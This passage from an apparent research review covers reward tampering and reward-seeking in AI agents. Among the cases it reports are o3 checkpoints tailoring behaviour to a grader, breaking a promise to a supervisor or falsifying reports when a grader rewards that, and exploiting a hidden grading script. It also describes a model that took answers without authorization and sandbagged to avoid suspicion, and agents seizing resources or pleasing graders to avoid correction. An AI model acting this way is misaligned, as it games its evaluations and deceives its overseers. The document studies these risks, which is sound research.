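The approval ratings came from a network trained on the true reward, so the supervisor was unusually well informed. The results are mostly averages of only two training runs, and the ordinary agent's tampering rate varied by 20 percentage points between runs. The method is also quite different from Dewey's and Hibbard's, because it protects the feedback an agent learns from instead of giving the agent its own utility function.

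### Judging what to learn

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, came much closer to the original idea. Their method, MCVL, treats learning as a kind of self-modification. Before an agent learns from a surprising experience, it predicts what kind of agent it would become and judges that future agent by its present values.

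MCVL is an addition to an ordinary learning algorithm that stores experiences and trains on them repeatedly. Each experience records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent also has a reward model, which predicts the reward for an action in a state, and a value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow. When a new experience arrives, MCVL works as follows:

1. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the agent stores the experience without further checks.
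2. Otherwise, the agent makes two copies of itself. One trains on the stored experiences alone and the other trains on the same experiences plus the new one, for the same number of steps.
3. The agent simulates how each copy would behave from the same starting states, and scores both with its present reward model and value function.
4. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores at least as high as the other, the agent stores the experience. If not, it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

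The score for a simulated run of $n$ steps is

$$\hat r_0+\gamma\,\hat r_1+\gamma^2\,\hat r_2+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1}\,\hat r_{n-1}+\gamma^n\,\hat q_n,$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the reward that the reward model predicts at step $t$, $\hat q_n$ is the value function's estimate of the total from step $n$ onward, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The agent keeps the reward model and the value function fixed during the comparison. It evaluates the change as a realistic agent would, but the 2016 theorem assumed that the agent knew what each modification would do. MCVL finds out by training a copy.

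In one task, the agent has to move a box upward, but a faulty cell at the bottom gives a reward of 5 whenever the agent presses it. An agent that learns from this reward soon presses the cell repeatedly, which drives the box down. The reward model was trained only on data without this reward, so it gives that behavior a low score, and MCVL rejects the experience. In a control version, the cell that gives the reward of 5 is at the top, where it doesn't interfere with the task, and MCVL accepts every experience.

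The copies have to train for many steps, typically 5,000 in the grid tasks and 10,000 in the robot tasks. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single training step, the check did not reliably prevent the hack. One step barely changes behavior, and by the time the behavior does change, the reward model and value function already score it highly.

Simpler rules did worse. Discarding every experience with a surprising reward also discarded useful information, and the agent never reached the best performance. Replacing the suspicious reward with a punishment was less effective because the punished experiences stayed in storage and discouraged the copies from developing the bad behavior, so later checks had less to detect.

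### What the guarantee covers

Suppose each copy's score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true return that copy would achieve. Opryshko and colleagues prove that MCVL then rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$.

For example, let $\varepsilon$ be 1 and suppose the copy without the new experience would achieve a true return of 10, so its score is at least 9. If the copy with the experience would achieve only 7, its score is at most 8, and MCVL rejects the experience. If that copy would achieve 8.5, its score could be 9.5 while the other copy's is 9, and MCVL might accept the experience even though it lowers the true return.

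How large $\varepsilon$ can be depends on the errors of the two learned parts:

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R+\gamma^n\varepsilon_Q,$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function. With the usual grid settings, $\gamma=0.95$ and $n=30$, a reward error of 0.05 per step contributes up to 0.79, even if the value function is perfect. An experience that costs up to about 1.6 could therefore get through, on a scale where the maximum reward at every step would be worth 20. The real danger is probably smaller, because both copies get their scores from the same model and many of its errors cancel out.

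The guarantee covers one decision at a time and does not limit the total harm from many small losses. It also assumes that the reward model is accurate about the behavior of a copy that has learned to cheat, but the clean starting data contain no examples of cheating.

### Seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid tasks and on three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo:

| Task | Planted flaw |
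|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell pays 5 for behavior that moves the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for rocks from -1 to 10 |
| Reacher, a robot arm | Holding the arm in a small region for 15 steps pays 50 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Running fast and hitting the ground hard triggers a false bonus |
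| HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot | Running fast with its front end low triggers a false bonus |

Each method ran ten times per task. The comparison methods were the ordinary learner without MCVL, an "Oracle" trained on the true reward and a "Frozen" agent that stopped learning after its initial training. The ordinary learners exploited the flaws. MCVL performed about as well as the Oracle in all seven tasks, although it never saw the true reward. The Frozen agent did much worse on the robot tasks, so MCVL was not just preserving what the agent had already learned. The checks made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

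A more common safeguard penalizes an agent for departing from a trusted policy. In Rocks and Diamonds, any penalty strong enough to rule out cheating also ruled out the Oracle's behavior, which was the improvement the designers wanted. But in Absent Supervisor, some versions of the penalty worked in every run.

### What the experimenters supplied

MCVL needs to start with experiences that contain no cheating. Without this initial training, it behaved like the ordinary learner. For the grid tasks, this clean data came from a version of each task built without the flaw, which requires knowing what the flaw is. For the robots, random behavior was enough because it almost never triggered the false bonuses. In Box Moving, just 300 training steps on clean data were enough to protect every run.

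Hibbard's agent has almost the opposite requirement, since its training has to include the delusion box. MCVL can do without this experience because, in most of the tests, the experimenters used the environment to simulate the copies' behavior. In Box Moving, the simplest task, they used a learned model instead, and the method still worked.

Tomato Watering is the closest of the seven tasks to the original delusion box, and MCVL succeeded there only when the experimenters supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes. Opryshko and colleagues compare this to a person wearing a virtual reality headset who still knows where they are. Hibbard's agent was supposed to acquire this knowledge by itself. The experiment therefore confirms that an agent can resist a delusion if its model represents the delusion correctly, but it does not test whether an agent can learn such a model, which the theorists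 found the hardest part.

It is less clear how much the checks contributed, because an agent trained without them matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks. This agent kept its initial reward model fixed and learned from all its experience. It is close to Dewey's agent because it maximizes a fixed scoring rule whatever reward arrives later. In Absent Supervisor, its true performance collapsed while MCVL's did not. It also did badly in Tomato Watering, but it lacked the special model there, so that comparison is unfair. In one of its Ant runs, the agent found errors in the fixed reward model and drove its predicted return far above anything it could achieve, which is the problem Demski raised with optimizing an approximate value function.

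The evidence for the checks therefore comes mainly from one task. Fixed scoring rules look better than one might have expected, at least where clean data teach the agent nearly everything about the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues expect the checks to matter more in harder settings, where a small set of clean data can't teach the agent that much.

MCVL also can't repair values that were wrong from the start. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent learned to collect bonuses repeatedly instead of finishing the course. If the initial reward model had assigned high value to those bonuses, MCVL would accept the behavior. For the same reason, it might reject experiences meant to correct a mistaken reward model. MCVL can also be less reliable in unfamiliar situations. In Absent Supervisor, it detected harmful experiences less consistently when the task showed ten supervisors instead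 of one, even though this changed only the task's appearance.

All of these agents were small, and the largest networks had two hidden layers of 256 units each. Opryshko and colleagues mention cheating by language models as a motivation but did not test MCVL on them. Training two copies of a model with billions of parameters for thousands of steps to check one experience would take an enormous amount of compute. Researchers who train language models to write code have tried a filter that needs less compute: a monitor flags solutions that look like cheating, and the training process drops or penalizes them. Such a monitor has to recognize cheating, whereas MCVL doesn't need to because it evaluates the agent that would result from the experience.

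### Planners with learned world models

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, and the Dreamer series of agents look more like Hibbard's design than most trained systems do. MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by searching ahead in a model it had learned. Dreamer learns a model of its environment and then trains its policy on imagined experience inside that model. Both summarize their observations in internal states and use a learned predictor to estimate the reward in each imagined state.

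Uesato and colleagues describe current-RF optimization as fitting a world model and a reward function to data, then optimizing the policy only against these learned models. Dreamer is similar by that description. Its reward predictor is fixed during planning, and the agent's imagined actions cannot alter it.

The difference lies in how the predictor learns. An agent that predicts rewards and an agent that scores states choose the policies $\pi$ that maximize, respectively,

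$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i>t}r_i\;\Big|\;s_t,\pi\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i>t}R(S_i;\theta_t)\;\Big|\;s_t,\pi\Big].$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward the agent will actually receive, including any effects of tampering. MuZero and Dreamer train their predictors to match that reward, so they plan to maximize the expression on the left. Without tampering, the two expressions can be equal.

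Suppose the cleaning robot is a planner of this type and gets a reward of 1 whenever its camera shows a clean room. One day, a photograph falls over the lens, and the robot receives 1 in a dirty room. Its predictor learns that a covered lens is worth 1, so the robot now prefers covering the lens to cleaning, which succeeds only 80 percent of the time. Hibbard's agent would learn from the same accident that a covered camera always reads "clean", but it would still assign a dirty room a utility of 0. The accident would therefore give it no reason to cover the lens, even if both agents had the same world model.

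A planner that has never seen such an accident may behave well for a long time, because nothing has led its predictor to give a covered lens a high value. This protection lasts only until the predictor learns or infers otherwise. That is why Opryshko and colleagues had to keep the reward model fixed in the comparison without checks. Otherwise, it would have learned the false bonuses, and the agent would have behaved like an ordinary reward maximizer.

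Dreamer's reward predictor could be trained on clean data and then fixed while the world model goes on learning, but the predictor takes the world model's internal states as input, and further training can change what those states mean, as in the example of (0.9, 0.1) becoming (0.1, 0.9). Fixing the world model as well would keep the meanings stable, but the agent could then never learn about a kind of tampering that was absent from its training data. MuZero has a further problem because its internal states only have to support predictions of rewards, values and moves, not reproduce what the agent observes. If the reward comes from the camera, the model does not have to distinguish a clean room from a dirty room behind a permanently covered lens.

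## Do reward-trained agents in fact seek reward?

Training an agent with reward does not guarantee that it will want reward. However, as training went on, at least one recent language model relied more and more on what it believed its grader would reward. The theorists who proposed alternatives to reward maximizers took the simpler view that reward-trained agents do seek reward. Dewey wrote in *Learning What to Value* as if this goal followed from what reinforcement learning is. Everitt and Hutter wrote that the goal of such an agent is to optimize a reward signal, and that a sufficiently intelligent chess player "will instead realise" that it can modify its sensors.

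Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, applied the premise to programs that already existed. In a footnote, they set aside "today's reinforcement learning agents, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward", because they had in mind a future AI with a utility function of the kind that Dewey and Hibbard described. They also doubted that a reinforcement learner could become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect its hardware. This is hard to reconcile with the fear of wireheading, since an agent must know something about its hardware to hijack it deliberately.

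### What the premise combines

The premise combines three claims that need different kinds of support. The first is the mathematical claim that a policy that maximizes expected reward will tamper whenever tampering yields more expected reward. Ring and Orseau's delusion box argument supports this claim. The second is that training a neural network with reward produces a policy that aims at reward. The third is that a real system would discover a way to tamper and be able to use it.

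Suppose the cleaning robot is a neural network that has trained for 10,000 episodes, with a reward of 1 whenever its camera showed a clean room. Nobody covered the camera during training, so a network whose goal was clean rooms and a network whose goal was "clean" readings would have behaved identically and earned the same reward. The mathematics shows that covering the camera would now earn more, but it doesn't establish which of the two networks the training produced, or whether that network has learned that a photograph can fool a camera.

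### Why a capable agent might test its own sensors

The most careful defense of the premise is *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. Ring and Orseau had assumed that their agent explored enough to become confident that the box existed, while Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a capable agent would have a reason to find out whether it existed.

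The agent has to learn how its actions lead to reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile. The reward might depend on people smiling or only on the state of the camera. Both explanations fit everything the agent has seen, but it can test them by gluing a photograph of a smiling person to the camera.

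Whether the test is worth making depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the cleaning robot earns an average of 0.8 per step by cleaning and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that only the camera's reading matters. If it covers the camera for one step and is wrong about this, it loses 0.8. If it is right, it gains 0.2 in that step and in every later one. With $N$ steps left, the test pays when

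$$0.01\times0.2\,N>0.99\times0.8,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad N>396.$$

A robot that plans 100 steps ahead would not run the test, but one that plans a million steps ahead would run it even if it gave the camera explanation a probability of only one in 200,000.

The argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends them one by one and discusses where they might fail:

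| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | A task such as chess, where an agent can succeed without asking where reward comes from |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts accordingly | An agent that training keeps close to human behavior |
| It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the sensor | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards |
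| It can test that hypothesis cheaply | An agent that plans only a short way ahead |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it can probably manage it, given enough possible actions | An agent sealed in a box with its operator during each episode |
| It can beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win | An agent of merely human ability |

The first four assumptions imply that the agent would try to control its reward. The other two are about whether it would succeed if people tried to stop it. Cohen and his coauthors conclude that it would, and that it would keep taking energy and other resources to protect its sensors from ever more remote dangers.

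Cohen's remarks about chess are a problem for the standard illustration of wireheading. For a program whose only information is chess positions, "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating the game and the memory cell that stores the result. Cohen thinks such a program would probably be hugely biased toward the simpler hypothesis. Everitt and Hutter's chess agent is a better candidate for wireheading because it moves a limb and has physical sensors. Cohen expects most economically useful agents to be better candidates too, since they would have to model the real world.

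### Reward as a change to the network

The main objection to the premise concerns what reward does during training. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient learning, an agent in situation $s$ takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and the training algorithm then changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability the network gives to the action, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. The reward only scales the change. The formula doesn't require the network to receive reward as an input, represent it, or seek it.

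Training can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries. If the cleaning robot accidentally covers its camera in one of every million episodes on average, the chance that it does so during 10,000 episodes of training is about 1 percent. In the *REALab* experiments, the agents likewise never learned to move the blocks that stored their reward if those blocks were too far away.

Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but the proofs typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. A household robot that did this would drive down the stairs long before it learned everything about its camera.

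Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, whatever happens inside them. Defenders of the premise can cite this as support, but training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as clean rooms. An agent can also be selected for an outcome without seeking it. Evolution, for example, selected people for passing on their genes, yet many people use contraception.

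Trained networks can acquire goals that are neither the reward nor what the designers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

If the objection is correct, more intelligence need not lead to tampering. A robot that had learned to want clean rooms might understand how to cover its camera and still not do it, because the room would stay dirty. It would judge the plan by its current goal, as Dewey wanted his agents to do, although no designer wrote that goal.

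### Can an agent earn reward without aiming at it?

Cohen replies that an agent cannot be extremely good at getting reward in general without trying to get it. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and then do more of it. Cohen argues that once the agent found that this strategy works, it would at least consider using it elsewhere. He grants that a specialist chess program could succeed just by trying to win.

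This shows that a versatile agent must be able to work out what brings reward, but not that it ultimately wants reward. A person can learn a new game by watching the score and still have no interest in editing the file where the score is stored. Cohen treats "do what causes success" and "do what causes reward" as the same impulse when reward measures success, but they differ when the agent can raise the measure without succeeding, which is the case that matters here.

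Critics of the premise also point out that people learn partly from reward signals in the brain, yet few devote their lives to triggering those signals. Cohen answers that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because many of their desires are innate. An agent that got all its goals from reward might therefore behave quite differently. He is right that the comparison with people is weak evidence, but his answer doesn't show what such an agent would want.

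Whether reward-trained agents seek reward probably depends on the learning algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show how broad that range is. The claim that agents seek reward comes closest to being true by construction for MuZero, which searches for actions with high predicted reward, and Dreamer, which trains its policy to achieve high predicted reward. Even these agents will tamper with their reward only if their predictor assigns high reward to tampering.

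Part of the objection that reward-trained agents need not seek reward is weaker for language models. A robot that starts from random parameters has no concept of reward early in training, so training has no thoughts about reward to reinforce. A language model learns about reinforcement learning, graders and cheating from text before its own reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons about how it will be graded and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning.

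### What each answer means for the designs

If Cohen is right, designers need to give agents a different goal, but he doubts that the existing proposals go far enough. He expects that an agent using current-RF optimization would create other agents to feed it the observations its reward function scores highest. The proposed fix for false inputs would, in his view, work only if designers could supply a perfect model of the world. He thinks the other danger, that a model-based agent would rewrite a known reward function, is a "phantom" because the agent need not model that function as something it could change. He sees more promise in agents that plan only a short way ahead, stay close to human behavior or stop learning at some point.

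If the objection is right, replacing the reward with a utility function might achieve very little. Suppose the designers write a good function $U$ and train a network on its scores. The scores then serve as just another reward, and the network might learn to pursue something that only correlated with them during training. Dewey's and Hibbard's arguments apply only if the trained agent actually compares plans by $U$. Designers would therefore have to worry less about an agent that seizes its reward and more about which goal the training had produced.

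### Cheating on a test and wanting reward

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, does not prove that the model seeks reward, because a model can cheat for several reasons. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that marks difficult programming tests to be skipped, which might be a narrow habit that involves no reasoning about reward. Conversely, a model that cares strongly about its grader might never cheat, because it believes that the grader rewards honest work.

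Højmark and his colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, therefore define reward-seeking by its cause, as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behavior. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output, such as a reward model in training or a monitor after release.

Some models mention graders in their written reasoning. In one test, a user asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in 39 to 42 percent. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. The model gained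 unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

These transcripts are hard to interpret. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and what it writes does not always match what it does. Telling a model what its grader wants and watching the result is also unreliable. In one test, a model saw the instruction as a trap and sided with its developers. In another, a model chose to serve users because it thought the graders would reward that.

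### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues got around this by training the belief into the model. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the Python language, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

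$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

Here $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy's code shows the feature $f$, such as list comprehensions. The brackets show what the copy believes, where $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$ and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the developer prefers the opposite. If the copy that believes the grader prefers list comprehensions uses them 70 percent of the time and the other copy uses them 30 percent of the time, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. Comparing two copies is necessary because a single set of documents might make list comprehensions more common just by mentioning them often, or by leading the model to think that users want them too.

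The researchers applied this to several saved checkpoints of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three style features, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as training continued. The gap between two competing authorities changed comparatively little when neither was the grader. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

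A test of honesty gave the most striking result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other said the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates, each based on about 300 attempts:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
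|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents also said the leadership wanted the task finished. It would have scored well on an ordinary honesty test. Without the invented documents, it broke the promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both made honesty more prominent. In a second test, where the model was worse off if it did not falsify reports to a regulator, its sensitivity to the grader grew in the same way.

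To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which authority each version had been trained to flatter. The researchers also tested a version that the safety organization Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which was consistent with Redwood's judgment that it had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

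The results over training come from a single run, and the honesty tests compare only two points in it. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations. The experiment is still much better evidence than a transcript, because the researchers changed the belief and observed the effect on behavior.

### When training favors reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training would favor reasoning about reward over behavior that earns reward without such reasoning. It suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a run has 10,000 episodes. A trick that works on only one kind of task gets about 1,000 episodes of practice if there are 10 kinds, but only about 10 if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader checks could be useful in all 10,000 episodes in both cases.

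In the toy model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it was very improbable at the start, as long as there is enough variety. On a log-log plot of variety against initial probability, the boundary where reward-seeking begins to dominate is roughly a straight line, so for each tenfold drop in the initial probability, variety must increase by about the same factor.

Variety cannot be the whole explanation, however, because sincerely trying to do what the user wants is also useful in every kind of task. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something the user did not want. The harm from faulty graders therefore goes beyond the particular mistakes they let through. Højmark and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), among others, in which training on open reward hacking made models behave worse in situations unlike those in training. Inoculation prompting,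 a partial remedy, tells the model during training that the rewarded behavior is allowed. This brings the instructions closer to what the grader rewards, but the model can still carry undesirable behavior into new situations.

### How much of the premise survives

The theorists' premise was wrong about reinforcement learning in general, but some trained models do show a weaker form of the tendency the theorists feared. A reward maximizer compares whole futures by the total reward they contain, and would give up any task for a secure supply of reward. The o3 results show that a model leans toward its grader's preferences in the task at hand, but not that it plans to increase its future reward or would take control of the grader if it could. To show either of these, researchers would have to let a normally trained model choose, over a wide range of tasks, between raising its reward without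 doing the task and doing the task without the reward.

The measure also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else. An agent with its own utility function might please its grader during training so that nobody changes that function. It would look like a reward-seeker as long as the grader had power over it, and Dewey's change of formula would not prevent this.

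The claim about opportunity has held up better than the claim about training. In 2011, a delusion box was a thought experiment, and most learning agents could not access the program that scored them. Language models now work on computers where they can open files and run code. One version of o3 found a hidden grading script in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it.

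## Why did the proposals have little influence on deep learning practice?

Deep learning researchers knew about these proposals and cited them, but for more than a decade nobody published a practical test of the central idea. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to turn general worries about AI into problems that machine learning researchers could work on. They cited Dewey, Hibbard, Ring and Orseau, and the value reinforcement learning (VRL) paper, and they thanked Dewey and Orseau for their help.

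"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested ten remedies for reward hacking, one of which came directly from this literature. In "model lookahead", a planning agent receives reward based on the future states it anticipates instead of the present one. Designers could then penalize a plan to replace the reward function before the agent carried it out. This loses part of the original idea, because an agent that judges plans by its present utility function needs no penalty.

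*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) credited Dewey with the first formal treatment of how to make an agent act as its user intends. It also endorsed current-utility evaluation, stating that agents that plan this way have no incentive to change their reward functions. But this was one item in a list of advantages of planning agents, and the paper's main proposal was a different method. In 2026, Opryshko and colleagues wrote that none of the earlier works on the idea, which they dated from 2011 to 2021, had evaluated it in practice.

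The theory was known at one of the leading laboratories, so its limited influence has to be explained by the designs themselves or by what the laboratories needed, and not simply by practitioners being unaware of it. Jan Leike proofread the VRL paper in 2016, and a year later he helped develop the method that practitioners adopted instead. He and Everitt were coauthors in 2018. Both Everitt and Hutter were working at DeepMind by the time *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* was revised in 2021.

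### An unfinished theory

The designs were far from practical. AIXI is incomputable, Hibbard's search for the best model is infeasible, and the VRL agent took a single action in a world of 20 states. Everitt and Hutter called their results a "tentative starting point" and left open how to extend them to an agent that acts more than once. The mathematics of the basic formula also developed slowly, and in 2025 Wyeth and Hutter wrote that they seemed to be the first to treat general utility functions for such agents rigorously.

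It was also hard to tell what a designer would gain from these proposals. Everitt, Hutter and their coauthors wrote in 2021 that it had not always been clear which safety property each method provided, or under what assumptions. They noted that Hibbard had shown only in specific cases that his utility functions solve the delusion box problem.

These gaps are well documented, but it is an inference that they put practitioners off. Deep learning researchers often use methods without theoretical guarantees. Leike and his coauthors saw a "dire lack" of such guarantees for popular neural networks, but researchers used them anyway. The 2021 paper also separated the main ideas from AIXI and included pseudocode for several agents, though it still described practical, scalable algorithms as an important next step.

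### Nowhere to put a utility function

In the VRL paper, Everitt and Hutter conceded that designers would struggle to write a good utility function for a neural network because they cannot easily tell what its internal states represent. They added that ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem because designers only have to supply rewards, which they can do without looking inside the agent.

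Dewey's utility functions avoid the agent's internal states by scoring histories, but they are hard to use in practice. Amodei and colleagues granted that some function of actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but warned that its long-term dependencies are often too complicated for anyone to use it. For the cleaning robot, whether a "clean" reading deserves any credit could depend on whether the robot applied a piece of tape thousands of steps earlier.

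VRL was meant to work even with opaque states, since the agent only compares two probabilities. But the agent must be able to estimate the probability of a given reward in a given state, and many of the successful agents of the time did not estimate such probabilities.

Most of the deep reinforcement learning systems that became famous between 2013 and 2016 were model-free. They learned which actions led to reward without learning to predict how those actions would change the world. DeepMind's Atari player, for example, estimated the total reward that would follow each joystick movement. AlphaGo planned ahead, but its programmers supplied the rules of Go, and no move could change how the game was scored.

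A model-free cleaning robot would learn a single value for covering its camera with a photograph, based on the rewards that followed. It would not predict whether the room was still dirty, so a model-based utility function would have no predicted state to evaluate. The designers could compute $U$ outside the robot and send it the result, but that result would act as another reward.

None of these researchers attributed the neglect to model-free learning, so this explanation is also an inference. Leike and colleagues support it indirectly. When they described the standard techniques in 2018, they named Q-learning and policy gradients, both model-free, and presented current-utility evaluation as something only a planning agent could do.

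Later events suggest that the lack of agents that planned with learned models cannot be the whole explanation. From 2019, MuZero and the Dreamer agents planned this way, and their designers trained them to predict the reward they received. Such agents made Hibbard's design easier to try, but their designers had no pressing reason to try it.

### Agents too weak to tamper

The best-documented explanation is that reward tampering was not yet a practical problem. Amodei and colleagues wrote that the relatively simple systems of 2016 might never show such failures, or that developers could correct them without much harm. If an advertising system fell into a bad feedback loop, its owners would lose some revenue until they replaced it. They also suggested that researchers might have studied the problem so little because an agent may have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously.

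Leike and colleagues called the existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived" and thought that good software design might be enough to prevent it. Everitt, Hutter and their coauthors agreed in 2021 that current agents mostly lacked the capability to tamper. They gave one possible exception, citing Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes".

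An Atari agent cannot access the program that keeps its score, so a safeguard against tampering would not have raised that score. It might have lowered the score or made training more expensive. Researchers who compared agents by their scores therefore had no reason to add such a safeguard.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Practitioners did have a related problem, because many tasks have no reward function. People can recognize a good backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) solved this for simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and his coauthor Dario Amodei had also helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

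Their method runs three processes at once:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains it to maximize the reward that a separate network, the reward model, predicts.
2. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit the choices people have made so far.

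The reward model gives a score $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$ to each observation and action. Let $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ be the total scores of two clips. The model then predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

$$\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}}.$$

If the totals are 3 and 2, the predicted probability is about 73 percent. If people choose the second clip, training lowers the first total and raises the second. Chess ratings use the same formula to predict who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

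The method needed little human time. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* stressed that the people giving feedback needed no technical experience. They also didn't need to know about the agent's internal states.

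Leike and his coauthors centered their 2018 research agenda on this method, which they called reward modeling. They considered it practical because it fits into existing machine learning, so any progress in supervised learning improves the reward model and any progress in reinforcement learning improves the agent. Users of reward modeling could keep their learning algorithm and change only the source of the reward, whereas users of Hibbard's design would have had to replace the algorithm.

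### What reward modeling kept and what it dropped

Like Dewey's value learners, a reward modeling system infers the goal from evidence, so its designers don't have to write it down. Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could count as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal game in which a robot tries to maximize a reward function that only its human partner knows.

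Their reward model also resembles Dewey's utility function. It scores observations and actions and adds up the results to give a learned score for a stretch of the agent's history. In the Atari experiments, however, it used only the last four observations and ignored actions. Ring and Orseau had shown in 2011 that a utility function of observations alone gives an agent a reason to use the delusion box.

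The two approaches differ in what happens after the evidence arrives:

| | Value learning | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| What the system believes about the goal | A probability for each candidate utility function | One estimate, averaged over several networks |
| How it scores a possible future | By what it would believe at the end of that future | By its present estimate |
| What leads it to ask people | The agent asks when the answer is worth the cost | A separate rule picks clips on which the networks disagree |
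| What protects the evidence | A coherent set of beliefs or, in VRL, a limit on the agent's actions | People correct the reward model during training |

Unlike a value learner, the agent in Christiano's experiments has no reason of its own to find out what people want. It maximizes the current predicted reward, and another part of the system chooses what to ask people. This makes the agent much easier to train, because it never has to predict how its goal might change.

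Reward modeling also makes a simpler assumption about errors. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This assumption accounts for careless mistakes but not for mistakes the agent causes. If the cleaning robot tapes a photograph over its lens, every later clip shows a clean room. The evaluators will consistently prefer these clips, and the reward model will learn to give them high scores.

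OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to hold its hand in front of them, which looked like a successful grasp on camera. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues for the evaluators.

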